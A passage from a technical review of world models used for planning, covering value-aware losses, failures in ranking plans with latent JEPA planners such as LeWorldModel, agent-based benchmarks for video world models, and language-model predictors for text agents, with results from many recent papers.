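The advantage of these losses does not always carry over to harder tasks. PAML trains the model to give accurate policy gradients, the directions in which to adjust the policy. In a simple control problem with linear dynamics, PAML learned more slowly than maximum likelihood and ended with a lower return, but it did much better once the researchers added irrelevant variables. On more complex simulated robots, the two methods performed about equally well with or without irrelevant variables.

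TOM, which may be the best decision-aware method, also uses a modified likelihood loss. It is a distribution-correction method that weights each transition in the likelihood by its relevance to the current policy. It did significantly better than VaGraM in all but one of the environments where its developers compared them.

TD-MPC2 is stronger evidence that value prediction works at scale. It combines value, reward and self-prediction losses, and it substantially outperformed earlier leading methods, including DreamerV3, on a set of 104 continuous-control tasks. But the comparison is between whole systems that differ in many ways, so it does not show how much the value loss contributed.

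Engineers can also improve the predictive loss without using value. In *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning*, Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe (2026) trained models over many consecutive steps, in one version by feeding the model its own predictions. They also replaced the likelihood with a score that is less sensitive to outliers. Across 18 dynamical systems and data from an unstable real robot, this gave better long-range predictions than single-step likelihood training. They measured prediction quality but not the decisions an agent would make with these models.

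Wei and colleagues point out that decision-aware models are also harder to inspect and repair, because accuracy is no longer the goal. If two errors cancel out in the value estimate, an engineer who corrects only one of them can make the agent's decisions worse.

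## Latent models that predict well but rank plans badly

Value-aware losses need a reward, but many recent world models learn from recordings that contain none. For these models, the user sets the task with a picture of the goal, and the planner has to measure how close each predicted future comes to it. If the measure is poor, the agent can choose badly even when the predictions are accurate.

### How LeWorldModel plans

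A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, turns images into vectors and predicts future vectors instead of future images. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, built a small one with about 15 million parameters. Its encoder turns each video frame into a vector z of 192 numbers. Its predictor takes recent vectors and an action, and outputs the next vector ẑ. Training minimises

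‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖² + λ · SIGReg

With the first term alone, the model could give every image the same vector, which is the useless solution that Zhu describes. In one test in *VPFlow* (2026), a model without protection against this collapse had a prediction error close to zero, but the agent never reached its goal. SIGReg prevents the collapse by pushing the vectors towards a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction.

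For planning, the encoder converts the current image and the goal image into vectors. The cost of an action sequence is the squared distance between the last predicted vector and the goal vector:

cost = ‖ẑ_H − z_goal‖²

The planner searches for a low-cost sequence with the cross-entropy method, which Lambert and colleagues also used. In each round, it draws 300 sequences from a normal distribution, then uses the mean and spread of the 30 with the lowest costs, called elites, to set the distribution for the next round.

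After 10 rounds (30 in one task), the planner returns the mean of the final distribution. Only the order of the costs affects the search. Multiplying every cost by ten would not change the returned plan, but swapping the costs of a good plan and a bad one could.

An agent using model-predictive control can take several actions before replanning. Maes and colleagues had the LeWorldModel agent plan 25 steps and carry out all of them before replanning.

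LeWorldModel beat two other latent models, PLDM and DINO-WM, at pushing a T-shaped block into position (Push-T) and at moving a two-jointed arm (Reacher). It did worse than both at TwoRoom, the simplest of the four tasks, in which a dot moves between two rooms through a door. A linear formula recovered the dot's position from LeWorldModel's vectors as accurately as from PLDM's, so missing information does not explain the worse result.

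### Two rooms and a wall

In an invented example, the agent stands against a wall and the goal is 10 units away on the other side. The door is 40 units along the wall, so the route is 90 units long. If one plan covers 50 units of movement, the best plan ends just through the door, 40 units from the goal. Staying put leaves the agent only 10 units away, so a planner that minimises distance to the goal never sets off, even if its predictions are perfect. A useful objective would reflect how many actions separate two states, which distance does not do here.

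*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) tested a reproduction of LeWorldModel and found that the distance between its vectors is also a poor measure of progress toward distant goals. The agent reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of those 100 steps away. The predictor was still accurate well beyond the planner's 25-step horizon. At 75 steps, its error was 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moved. But the distance between vectors stopped rising once two positions were about 80 units apart and fell slightly beyond about 120 units, so moving away from a distant goal could lower the cost. In 26 of the 37 failures, the agent finished farther from the goal than it started.

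Singh then replaced only the cost. The distance between positions decoded from the vectors raised success on the distant goals from 26% to 88%. A small network trained to predict how many frames separate two images in a recording raised success to 98%, although its estimates tracked spatial distance less closely than the decoded positions did. For positions equally far apart in space, this network's estimate was 24% higher when the wall lay between them, whereas the original cost was 4% lower.

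Singh also compared four trained models. The better a model's vector distances tracked true distance, the more often it succeeded on distant goals. Success had no such relation to prediction accuracy. The three models with a reported one-step error had errors of 0.116, 0.410 and 0.829, and success rates of 26%, 14% and 80% respectively. Singh calls this relation inverse, but the model with the middle error does not fit. The comparison covers only four models, and their training settings also differed.

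*World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the original cost is barely affected by position. The cost is a squared distance summed over all 192 numbers in the latent vector, and the part that encodes position contributed less than 1% of the total. Planning with that part alone succeeded 90.8% of the time on one set of TwoRoom episodes, compared with 1.7% for the rest of the vector. A larger search with the original cost, using 1,000 candidates and 20 rounds, did not help.

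On another set, with goals far from the starting points, a cost trained on the time between recorded frames raised success from 7.0% to 96.7%. But the recordings have to show the connections that matter. The agent never succeeded when they contained few doorway crossings, and a cost trained with the usual vertical wall failed when the researchers made the wall horizontal.

### Training for what is reachable

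These repairs leave the world model unchanged. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead changes how the model is trained, using a method called RC-aux. In ordinary training, the model predicts one step at a time from real images, but during planning its predictions are fed back into it. RC-aux therefore trains the model to predict several steps in a row from its own output.

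It also trains a small network, R(z, z′, h), to estimate whether the agent can get from z to z′ within a budget of h steps. If z′ came Δ steps after z in a recording, the training label is 1 when h is at least Δ and 0 otherwise. Two frames 12 steps apart count as reachable with a budget of 15 but not with a budget of 5. Without examples where the budget is too small, the network could ignore the budget and learn only whether two frames came from the same recording. During planning, a high estimate that the goal is reachable in the remaining steps lowers a plan's cost.

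Li, Li and colleagues compared RC-aux with a LeWorldModel that had received additional ordinary training. Success rates, in percent, were:

| Task | LeWorldModel | With RC-aux |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | 52.8 | 83.6 |
| TwoRoom | 88.8 | 98.0 |
| Reacher | 82.8 | 87.2 |
| Cube | 72.8 | 76.0 |
| Push-T | 91.2 | 90.8 |

The two large gains are in the tasks with a wall. The differences on the other three tasks are smaller than or similar to the variation between groups of test episodes. *VIScore* (Wu, Balestriero and Levine, 2026) puts the standard deviation of a single 50-episode test of such models at about 6 points.

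Which of the two training changes helped more depended on the environment. With the original planner, multi-step prediction alone raised success on Wall from 52.8% to 69.6%, while the reachability signal alone raised it to 60.0%. In TwoRoom, most of the gain came from the reachability signal, which raised success from 84.8% to 92.4%. The reachability labels are imperfect because a recording may show a detour between two states that a shorter route also connects. The network then learns that the second state is out of reach when it is not.

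### Measuring how well the cost ranks plans

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, proposed measuring the ranking directly. Their Plan-Real Spearman takes 30 pairs of start and goal and draws 64 random plans for each. It ranks the plans once by the model's cost and once by how far from the goal they end in the simulator. If d is the difference between a plan's two ranks and there are no ties, the agreement between n plans is

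ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / ( n(n² − 1) )

A Spearman correlation of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means reversed rankings. CEM-stage Spearman is the same calculation applied to the plans that the cross-entropy method (CEM) considers at the start and middle of its search, and to its final elites.

They applied both measures to LeWorldModel and to variants with extra training tasks. The first variant also learned to infer the action taken between two frames. The second, DA-LeWM, learned this and the action that a demonstrator took on the way to a given goal. The planner used the original distance cost in every case. The results for Push-T after one pass through the training data were:

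| | LeWorldModel | Action between frames | DA-LeWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 49.3% | 64.0% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of decoded state (R²) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Plan-Real Spearman | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Start of search | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Middle of search | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Final elites | 0.04 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

All three models encode the state about equally well, so testing what can be decoded from their vectors would miss the difference in success. Plan-Real Spearman (ρ) reflects part of that difference. But DA-LeWM succeeded far more often than the first variant with almost the same rank agreement, so something else must matter too. One reason may be that ρ weights all positions in the ranking equally. Swapping the best two plans lowers it as much as swapping the worst two, although only the first swap changes which plan looks best.

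The 43-point gap also reflects early training. After ten passes, DA-LeWM reached 98.7%, compared with a published 96% for LeWorldModel. Each variant had only one training run.

Among the elites, agreement is close to zero for every model. A bound from the same paper suggests why. Let ε be the largest error in the final predicted vector, and suppose the encoder stretches real distances by a factor between μ and L. Then

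μ · real cost − ε ≤ model's cost ≤ L · real cost + ε

With μ = 1, L = 1.2 and ε = 0.5, a plan with a real cost of 5 has a model cost of at most 6.5. The bound guarantees that it ranks ahead of another plan only if the other's real cost is above 7. Random plans often differ by that much, but the elites are similar to one another. A near-zero correlation between the elites' model and real costs may do little harm if they are all good plans. If some fail, the model cost does not help the planner avoid them. *D-JEPA* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case by training on the real outcomes of competing plans.

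### Scoring a step the agent never carries out

Many controllers plan H steps but carry out only the first K before replanning. The usual cost function still scores the predicted state at step H. Suppose H is 50 and K is 25. One plan reaches the goal at step 25 and then overshoots, while another waits for 25 steps and arrives at step 50. The second plan scores better, so the agent waits, replans from the same place and may wait again.

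*Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, a 2026 conference paper by Vesessook and Yang, shows that this can make a usable model look bad. Prefix scoring, which applies the cost at step K, repaired planning in Push-T and TwoRoom. Adding up costs along the whole path substantially repaired planning in a broader set of standard tasks. Maes and colleagues' tests avoided the problem because their agent carried out every step of the plan.

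Correct timing was not enough for deceptive navigation, where the agent has to move away from the goal before it can reach it. In a version of TwoRoom with a distant door, the best cost function that scored each plan with a single number succeeded in 26.5% of episodes. A system that set waypoints and used a local controller to reach them succeeded in 78.8% to 92.7%. Li, Wang and colleagues reached 96.7% with a single-number cost function in a different TwoRoom test, so this result does not rule out such functions in general.

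### Model, cost or search?

A failed plan can result from wrong predictions, a cost that misjudges outcomes, or a search that never tried a good plan. Each has its own test and its own remedies:

| Source of failure | Test | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | The cost ranks real outcomes well but predicted ones badly | Multi-step training; staying close to demonstrations |
| Cost | The cost ranks even real outcomes badly | A cost based on reachability or time; prefix scoring if it scores the wrong step |
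| Search | A known solution has a lower cost than every plan tried | More candidates; starting from demonstrations |

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, ran such tests on DINO-WM and a related model, JEPA-WM. In Push-T, the known solution had a lower cost than anything the planner had tried in 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures and 23 of JEPA-WM's 28, so the planner would have chosen that solution if its search had found it. Adding action sequences from similar demonstrations to the final candidates raised DINO-WM's successes from 62 to 78 out of 96.

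In Metaworld's robot-arm tasks, the known solution never had a lower cost than the planner's candidates. The cost function was sound, ranking a success ahead of a failure 94% of the time when given the real final images. With predicted images, its accuracy fell to 54%, close to chance. More search would mostly have found more plans that the model overrated, as in the optimizer's curse. Averaging the actions from similar demonstrations, without using the model, solved 127 of 168 new tasks. Using the model to choose among the demonstrations solved at most 87.

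The type of failure can change within a single task. When Jia and colleagues doubled the distance to the goal in Push-T, half of DINO-WM's failures became scoring failures. Reducing the numerical precision of the models had a similar effect.

Replacing the learned predictor with the real simulator is another way to isolate the model's errors. *IMWM* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2026) did this while keeping LeWorldModel's cost and search. Success rose from 66.2% to 76.8% on a cube-moving task but fell from 87.7% to 85.5% in TwoRoom. In 86 of the 87 TwoRoom failures, the recorded candidates included no plan that reached the goal. Gao and colleagues blame the search, and a method that included starting it from a retrieved demonstration raised success to 99.2%. However, the cost determines where the cross-entropy method searches next, so a misleading cost can also keep good plans out of the candidate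 set. That would fit the experiments in which changing only the cost fixed planning in TwoRoom.

How well a cost function works can also depend on the predictor. Singh's time-based cost worked very well with the reproduction, but with Maes and colleagues' released model it succeeded only 34% of the time on distant goals, compared with 70% for decoded position. The released model's predictions were less accurate, and its predicted vectors drifted away from those of real images. Singh had already added predicted vectors to the training data for the time-based cost, which made its estimates more accurate but did not close the gap.

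## Video world models tested by letting agents act on them

Latent planners judge a predicted future by the distance between two vectors, which can mislead them even when the prediction is right. Video generators predict the images themselves, so a person or another model can look at the predicted future and judge it. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, write such a model as

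p(v_{t+1:t+H} | o_t, a_{t:t+H−1}, l)

A video world model estimates the probability of the next H video frames, given the current observation o, a planned sequence of actions a and a task instruction l. The generated video can look convincing without following the actions, so several recent benchmarks let agents act on it and count how often they succeed. Their results mostly show that visual quality is a weak predictor of success, although other parts of these systems cause some of the failures.

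### How an agent plans with a video generator

In *World-in-World*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built a common test for video generators that accept different kinds of input. At each step, a proposer suggests a few plans, such as moving forward twice and then turning left. Software translates each plan into a text prompt, a camera path or a series of action codes, depending on the generator. The generator produces a video for each plan, and a scorer picks the plan whose video looks most promising. The agent carries out some or all of that plan and then replans, as in model-predictive control. In most experiments, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL both proposed the plans and scored the videos.

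### What the usual image scores measure

*Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test* (2026) and *WAM4D* (2026) describe the standard scores:

- PSNR measures how closely the pixels match the recorded frame. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a mean squared error of 0.01 gives 20 decibels and an error of 0.001 gives 30.
- SSIM compares the structure of small patches in the two frames, using their means and variances.
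- LPIPS measures how different two frames look to a trained vision network, so lower is better.
- FVD measures how far a collection of generated videos is from a collection of real ones, using the mean and covariance of their features. Lower is better here too.

FVD compares whole collections of videos, so its score would stay the same if someone shuffled the generated videos and paired each with the wrong actions. In tests on driving videos, *MAD* (2026) found that FVD also did not necessarily agree with human preference. Many benchmarks also use aesthetic and image-quality predictors, which rate a generated video without comparing it to a real one.

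### Four tasks in simulated environments

Zhang and colleagues' agents had to do four things:

- identify a partly hidden or awkwardly angled object, moving around for a better view (551 episodes)
- find the place where a given photo was taken (144 episodes)
- explore a building and answer a question about it (184 questions)
- control a robot arm in four tasks, such as stacking cups (200 episodes)

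In the first and third tasks, the generated views also served as extra evidence for the answer. The researchers tested eleven generators, including the commercial Runway Gen4, and gave some of them further training on videos paired with actions. The table shows success rates in percent, except for question answering, where a language model graded the answers and the scale runs from 0 to 100:

| World model | Recognition | Navigation | Questions | Robot arm |
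|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 35.4 | 45.7 | 44.5 |
| SVD (1.5 billion parameters) | 57.7 | 40.3 | 46.9 | 44.0 |
| SVD, further trained | 61.0 | 43.1 | 46.4 | 46.5 |
| Wan2.1 (14 billion) | 58.3 | 38.2 | 45.7 | 44.0 |
| Wan2.1, further trained | 62.6 | 45.1 | 48.2 | – |
| Wan2.2 (14 billion) | 59.5 | 43.1 | 47.2 | – |
| Wan2.2, further trained | 62.4 | 46.5 | 48.4 | – |
| Runway Gen4 | 64.8 | – | – | – |

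The generators helped most with recognition and navigation. None improved control of the robot arm without further training, and even with it, the best generator added only four successes in 200 episodes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that contact between objects is much harder to predict than a change of view. Small differences between generators could be due to chance, since a recognition rate near 60% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

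### Controllability and visual quality

For the recognition task, the researchers compared each model's success rate with its visual quality and its controllability. Models with high visual quality, measured as the average of an aesthetic score and an image-quality score from two predictors, often brought only small gains. Success rose with controllability, defined as 1 minus the LPIPS distance between the predicted view and the view the agent would really get. Some generators drifted or invented scenery when the plan contained only forward moves, which can mislead the planner.

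Controllability in this sense is also an image score, but unlike the aesthetic score, it compares the video with the real result of the action. A model that follows the command but draws the wrong furniture also loses points, so the score doesn't measure control alone.

*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating control by feeding robot actions into the same small generator in different ways. Without any action input, trajectory accuracy, which measures how closely the generated arm's path matches the recorded one, was 0.158. Adding the actions through cross-attention, a mechanism that lets the video network use information from a separate input, raised it only to 0.162. Drawing the actions as maps aligned with the image and attaching them to the video input raised it to 0.353.

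### More training data, larger generators and more compute

Zhang and colleagues conclude that further training on action data helps more than switching to a better generator. Training Wan2.1 on about 40,000 clips raised its recognition rate by 4.4 points, while replacing it with the newer Wan2.2 raised the rate by only 1.3. After both models were trained on action data, they performed about equally well. Increasing the training set from 400 to 80,000 clips raised the rate from 60.3% to 63.3% with Wan2.1 and from 56.8% to 61.0% with the much smaller SVD. Training on the standard set of 40,000 clips took 74 GPU-hours for Wan2.1 and 29 for SVD.

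However, the models in the table that received further training also received a 360-degree panorama, while the video generators without it saw only the view ahead. SVD trained on the front view alone had a recognition rate of 57.9%, almost the same as without further training. Wan2.1 still reached 62.3% with the front view, so its gain came mainly from the training. Runway Gen4 had the highest recognition rate of all, although it received no further training and took its instructions as text.

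Simulating more futures at decision time also helped. When the average number per episode rose from 3 to 11, the recognition rate with trained SVD rose from 53.4% to 61.0%. In other experiments, more search led planners to exploit errors in the model. Here the planner compared only two to five plans at a time, depending on the task, so it had little chance of finding one that the model badly overrated.

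### WorldArena's correlations

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WorldArena*, scored 14 models on videos of simulated two-armed robots. Their overall score, EWMScore, averages 16 measures, ranging from sharpness to trajectory accuracy. It had a correlation of 0.825 with human ratings of the videos, but lower correlations with two practical uses:

- As a data source, the model generates 25 example trajectories per task, and the researchers train a robot policy on them. The correlation with the policy's success was 0.600.
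- As an action planner, the model generates a video of the task, and a second network works out the robot actions that would produce it. The correlation with success was 0.360.

Policies trained on data from WoW, the model that worked best as a data source, succeeded 45% of the time at adjusting a bottle and 71% at clicking a bell, compared with 77% and 66% for policies trained on real data. When used as a planner, WoW succeeded in only 20% and 21% of attempts.

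These two correlations are very uncertain, because the practical tests covered only six models and each test had only two tasks. With six data points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Shang and colleagues also tested two models as policy evaluators. A robot policy acts inside the generated video, and the developer counts its successes there instead of running slow trials on a real robot. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) says that what matters in this use is how well the model predicts the policy's success rate. The researchers ran five versions of one policy in each model. Success rates in Ctrl-World closely followed those in the physics simulator, while those in Cosmos-Predict 2.5 followed them less closely. Ctrl-World had lower image quality than Cosmos-Predict 2.5 (0.35 against 0.45) but higher trajectory accuracy (0.48 against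 0.29). Both models overestimated the policies' success rates.

### ProWorld and the ranking of robot policies

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ProWorld*, built a model specifically for evaluating policies. It predicts the views from several cameras along with the robot's own state, such as its joint positions, because many policies need both to choose their next action. The researchers ran three policies on four tasks, first on a real robot and then inside each world model, and compared the 12 pairs of success rates:

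| World model | Correlation with real success rates | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| ProWorld | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Visual scores barely reflect this gap. On WorldArena's videos, ProWorld scored 45.8 out of 100 for image quality and Ctrl-World scored 42.4, though ProWorld's trajectory accuracy was much higher, at 62.2 against 48.2. ABot-PhysWorld, which was not in the policy test, had the best image quality in that comparison, at 61.0, but its trajectory accuracy was only 31.5. Wang and colleagues left out EWMScore because a lower frame rate can substantially raise its motion scores without improving the videos.

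Most robot recordings show successful attempts, so a model trained on them may show the robot lifting an object that it failed to grasp. ProWorld's training therefore included failures, which the researchers produced by replaying successful trajectories in a physics simulator with the arm slightly out of place and keeping the attempts in which it missed. Adding these failures raised the correlation only from 0.93 to 0.95, but made the predicted success rates more realistic. According to the fitted lines, a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed 26% of the time without the failure data and 19% with it. This matters to a developer deciding whether a policy is good enough to use, even if the ranking of policies stays the same.

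The real success rates came from 200 trials, about 17 for each combination of policy and task, so each rate has a standard error of up to 12 percentage points. The correlation also mixes differences between policies with differences between tasks, so a model that captured only task difficulty could score well without distinguishing the policies. The researchers had also fine-tuned ProWorld on recordings from the target robot and tasks, which may explain part of its lead.

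Ctrl-World did well in WorldArena's test, which used versions of a single policy in a simulator, and badly in this one, which used different policies on a real robot. A good result in one setting may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model will rank policies in another.

### Where visual quality does track usefulness

Ma and colleagues found a much closer link between visual quality and usefulness. They took videos of robot policies acting inside the world models of more than 100 teams in a public competition. Human raters scored each complete episode from 0 to 3. Measures of visual fidelity had an average correlation of 0.78 with these scores, and subject consistency, which measures whether objects keep their appearance, had a correlation of 0.88.

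The rating scale accounts for some of this, because the scores partly reflected visual quality. Raters gave an episode that predicted the correct outcome 3 points if the video was good and 2 if it was flawed, and they gave an episode that predicted the wrong outcome 1 or 0 on the same basis. In the ProWorld comparison, Ctrl-World had higher subject consistency than ProWorld (83.6 against 78.9) but was much worse at predicting success.

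Some visual measures had negative correlations even on this scale. The correlation was −0.45 for background consistency and −0.42 for photometric consistency, which measures how stable the textures are. Ma and colleagues point out that a completely still video can score well on both measures without responding to any action.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) provides stronger evidence that a good video generator can be useful. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team fine-tuned the Veo 2 generator on robot actions and used it to evaluate eight policies. The model ranked the policies accurately when checked against real trials. It also predicted which changes to a scene would hurt one policy most, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates. Unlike the models in WorldArena, it underestimated how often the policies would succeed.

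High visual quality may therefore help once a generator responds properly to actions. Incoherent video is also useless to a planner, so visual scores can identify the worst models even if they cannot rank the best ones. This could explain why the link was stronger in the competition, where the entries probably varied widely in quality.

### Errors in the scorer

Unlike physics simulators, video generators usually cannot report exactly where an object is. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 163 papers that built world models and found that only six let users query the state of objects or physical properties while the model was running. A person or program therefore has to judge success from the images, and an evaluator that is too lenient makes policies look better than they are.

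WorldArena and the 12-pair test in ProWorld both used vision-language models as judges. Ma and colleagues found that one such model's ratings of physical interaction had a correlation of −0.11 with human scores. A smaller model that they fine-tuned for this job gave the same score as the human raters for 88% of videos.

Improvements that appear to come from the world model can also come from the scorer. In one of Zhang and colleagues' robot-arm experiments, adding trained SVD raised a policy's success rate from 24.0% to 44.7%. But they had removed the text instruction from that policy so that it would propose more varied movements. The scorer still had the goal, so part of the gain may have come from restoring this information. Results also depended on which vision-language model was used. Without a world model, navigation success was 35.4% with Qwen2.5-VL and 13.2% with InternVL3. Adding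 a world model raised InternVL3's success rate to 41.0%.

### Errors in the action decoder

When a video generator acts as a planner, it produces a video of the task being done, and an action decoder infers the robot's movements from it. The robot may then fail because the decoder misread a correct video. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *WorldArena 2.0* by giving a decoder the true future images. The robot succeeded in 66% of attempts at adjusting a bottle, compared with 32% when the decoder received no future images, so even perfect predictions would have left about a third of attempts unsuccessful.

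*RoboWM-Bench* (2026) used more reliable decoders to extract actions from video. With real videos of successful attempts, the extracted actions succeeded again for 95.7% of robot videos and 97.1% of human-hand videos. The benchmark then ran actions extracted from generated videos in a simulator. Many of these actions failed, even though the videos had near-perfect scores on PAI-Bench, which tests how plausible a video looks. In one video, an object rose into the air although the fingers had only touched it. Across eight robot tasks, the average success rate was 22.5% for actions from Wan2.6's videos and 5% for those from Cosmos-Predict2.5. Fine-tuning Cosmos-Predict2.5 on 50 recordings per task raised its average to 49%.

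The decoder is therefore unlikely to have caused most of the failures in *RoboWM-Bench*, although it may do worse on generated videos than on real ones. Some generated videos showed a distorted robot arm, and the joint positions the decoder recovered from them put the real gripper in the wrong place. Each task also had only ten starting arrangements, so the results for individual tasks are rough.

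## Language models that predict the next observation for text agents

Text agents do not have to interpret images, unlike the agents in the video tests. The agent types a command such as "open drawer 2", and the environment returns a short description of the result. A language model can predict that description, and a program can compare the prediction with the real text word by word. But some of the most accurate predictors have led agents to worse choices. In one experiment, training an agent on correct observations improved its success only slightly more than training it on wrong ones.

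Most of this research uses a few simulated environments. In ALFWorld, the agent does household chores, such as heating an apple and putting it in a bin. In ScienceWorld, it does simple experiments. In TextWorld, it goes on quests, such as collecting the ingredients for a recipe. In WebShop, it has to buy a product that fits a description from a simulated online store.

### One-step lookahead

*PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared world models by using each in the same decision procedure across seven environments. Before each action, a language model suggests a default action and up to four alternatives. The software adds actions that the environment lists as available, up to a total of eight. The world model predicts the observation that would follow each action, and another language model reads the predictions and chooses an action. It departs from the default only if the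 predictions give a clear reason to.

The researchers measured fidelity mainly by token F1, which counts overlapping words:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the prediction + words in the real observation)

One of the world models was Word2World (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *From Word to World*), a language model fine-tuned to write the next observation. PatchWorld instead has a language model write a Python program for each environment, an approach other researchers have used for the rules of games. The program records the environment's estimated state, such as which drawers are open. After each action, it updates this record and predicts the next observation. To improve the program, PatchWorld replays recorded episodes, shows the language model where the predictions were wrong, and accepts a rewritten version only if it makes fewer or less serious errors.

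PatchWorld-Simple uses only this program. PatchWorld-Residual adds a lookup table of observations from the training recordings, which reproduces exact wording that the program's rules miss.

| World model | Token F1 | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.4% |
| Word2World | 0.85 | 63.5% |
| PatchWorld-Residual | 0.69 | 72.9% |
| Language model with a few examples | 0.64 | 75.7% |
| PatchWorld-Simple | 0.57 | 76.4% |

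Word2World made the best predictions, but the agent did worse with it than with no world model. In ScienceWorld, its F1 was 0.96, yet the agent's success rate fell from 83.5% to 66.7%. In WebShop, where its F1 was 0.63, the success rate fell from 56.0% to 22.6%. Across the eight world models compared, the correlation between F1 and success rate is about −0.3, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models.

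PatchWorld-Simple's lead is less secure. One of the seven environments is a set of mazes, and the whole dataset contains only 26, about a fifth of which the researchers kept for testing. The agent solved all the test mazes with PatchWorld-Simple and 83.3% without a world model, probably a difference of one maze. Excluding the mazes, the average is 72.4% with PatchWorld-Simple and 72.9% without a world model. Word2World's average is then 60.2%, so its poor result does not depend on the mazes. PatchWorld-Simple's clearer advantage is that its predictions need no language model at decision time, while the prompted language model used about 64,000 tokens per task for its predictions.

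### Separating good actions from bad ones

Bai and colleagues argue that a planner needs predictions that separate good actions from bad ones. Much of the text in an observation is the same whatever the agent does, so a model can get a high F1 score by reproducing that text without helping the agent choose.

In an invented example, an agent is looking for an apple that is in the fridge. If the agent opens the fridge, the environment will reply, "You open the fridge. The fridge is open. In it, you see an apple." One model predicts the same reply but ends it with "nothing" instead of "an apple". Twelve of its 13 words match, which gives an F1 of 0.89. Another model predicts "The apple turns up", which has an F1 of 0.22 but, unlike the first prediction, gives the agent a reason to open the fridge.

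Tests of modified versions of PatchWorld fit this explanation. A version that converted text directly to text, without an explicit record of beliefs, had almost the same F1 as PatchWorld-Simple (0.56 versus 0.57), but its success rate was 28 points lower, at 48.4%. Adding the lookup table to two rival methods that write programs raised F1 by 0.15 and 0.08 but changed success by only about one point, down in one case and up in the other.

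It is less clear why the lookup table might make PatchWorld itself worse. Bai and colleagues found slightly more distinct predictions per step with the table (4.87 against 4.73), so the table did not make the predictions for different actions identical. They conclude that performance depends on which differences between predictions influence the choosing model, but they did not measure this directly. Much of the measured drop comes from the mazes.

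### When better predictions increased reward

*How to Train Your World Model* (Ashok, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used a similar procedure. The agent proposes five actions, the world model predicts the result of each, and the agent rates the predicted results from 1 to 10 and takes the action with the highest rating. The researchers tested four language models as agents in ALFWorld, TextWorld, WebShop and two social settings. In Sotopia, the agent negotiates with a partner who has hidden goals, and in Chameleon, a word game, players try to identify the one who does not know a secret word.

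A language model measured fidelity by rating each prediction from 1 to 10. Two standard measures of text similarity had hardly varied between runs in which the agents behaved very differently. Utility was the agent's reward divided by the reward it earned when the real environment served as its world model.

The main comparison was between fine-tuning and retrieval, which shows the language model five similar transitions from past recordings before it predicts. Fine-tuning gave higher utility in 15 of 20 combinations of agent and environment. In TextWorld and Sotopia, retrieval had higher average fidelity but lower utility, though the differences were small. In TextWorld, retrieval averaged 4.59 on fidelity and 0.43 on utility, while fine-tuning averaged 4.57 and 0.46.

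For the largest agent, Gemma-4-31B, better predictions often did go with higher reward:

| World model | ALFWorld fidelity | ALFWorld utility | WebShop fidelity | WebShop utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.82 | – | 0.90 |
| Prompted without examples | 4.23 | 0.67 | 4.01 | 0.60 |
| Prompted with random examples | 5.01 | 0.72 | 4.29 | 0.69 |
| Retrieval | 5.11 | 0.86 | 5.81 | 0.92 |
| Fine-tuned | 6.18 | 0.89 | 6.43 | 0.94 |

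In both environments, and also in TextWorld, the two weaker world models made the agent perform worse and the two better ones helped it slightly. These results may differ from the PatchWorld results partly because the judge rated meaning rather than exact wording. Ashok and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to use retrieved examples. Across all settings, agents using this hybrid earned 77% of the reward they earned with the real environment as their model, compared with 60% for the next best method.

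A correct world model may not be enough if the agent cannot use it well. In *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, an agent completed 41.8% of 134 ALFWorld tasks without a world model and between 33.6% and 38.8% with five different ones. Each rate has a standard error of about 4 points, so some of these drops could be due to chance. The paper's method, which turns causal structure into predictions about the agent's possible actions, reached 49.6%. On airline customer-service tasks, the agent succeeded 39.1% of the time with this method but 23.8% with a model that had the true causal structure.

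### Whole episodes inside the model

One-step lookahead avoids the buildup of errors that *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text world models, warns about in longer simulations.

*From Word to World* tested both single predictions and whole episodes. Its authors fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters on episodes recorded by GPT-4o. The model then predicted the next observation exactly in 99.9% of ALFWorld cases, 98.6% of ScienceWorld cases, 70.6% of TextWorld cases and 79.1% of WebShop cases. For the longer test, seven different agents played whole episodes inside the model, and the researchers replayed the same actions in the real environment. They defined a consistency ratio:

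consistency = success rate of the replayed actions / success rate when acting in the real environment

The average ratio was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in ScienceWorld, 0.92 in TextWorld and 0.67 in WebShop. WebShop was harder because the model had to generate search results for a large and varied catalogue. When the simulation started from real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

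The high ratios have some limitations. In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the model received a full description of the starting state, including things the agent could not see. The ratio also compares overall success rates, so it can be close to 1 even if the agent succeeds at different tasks in the two settings.

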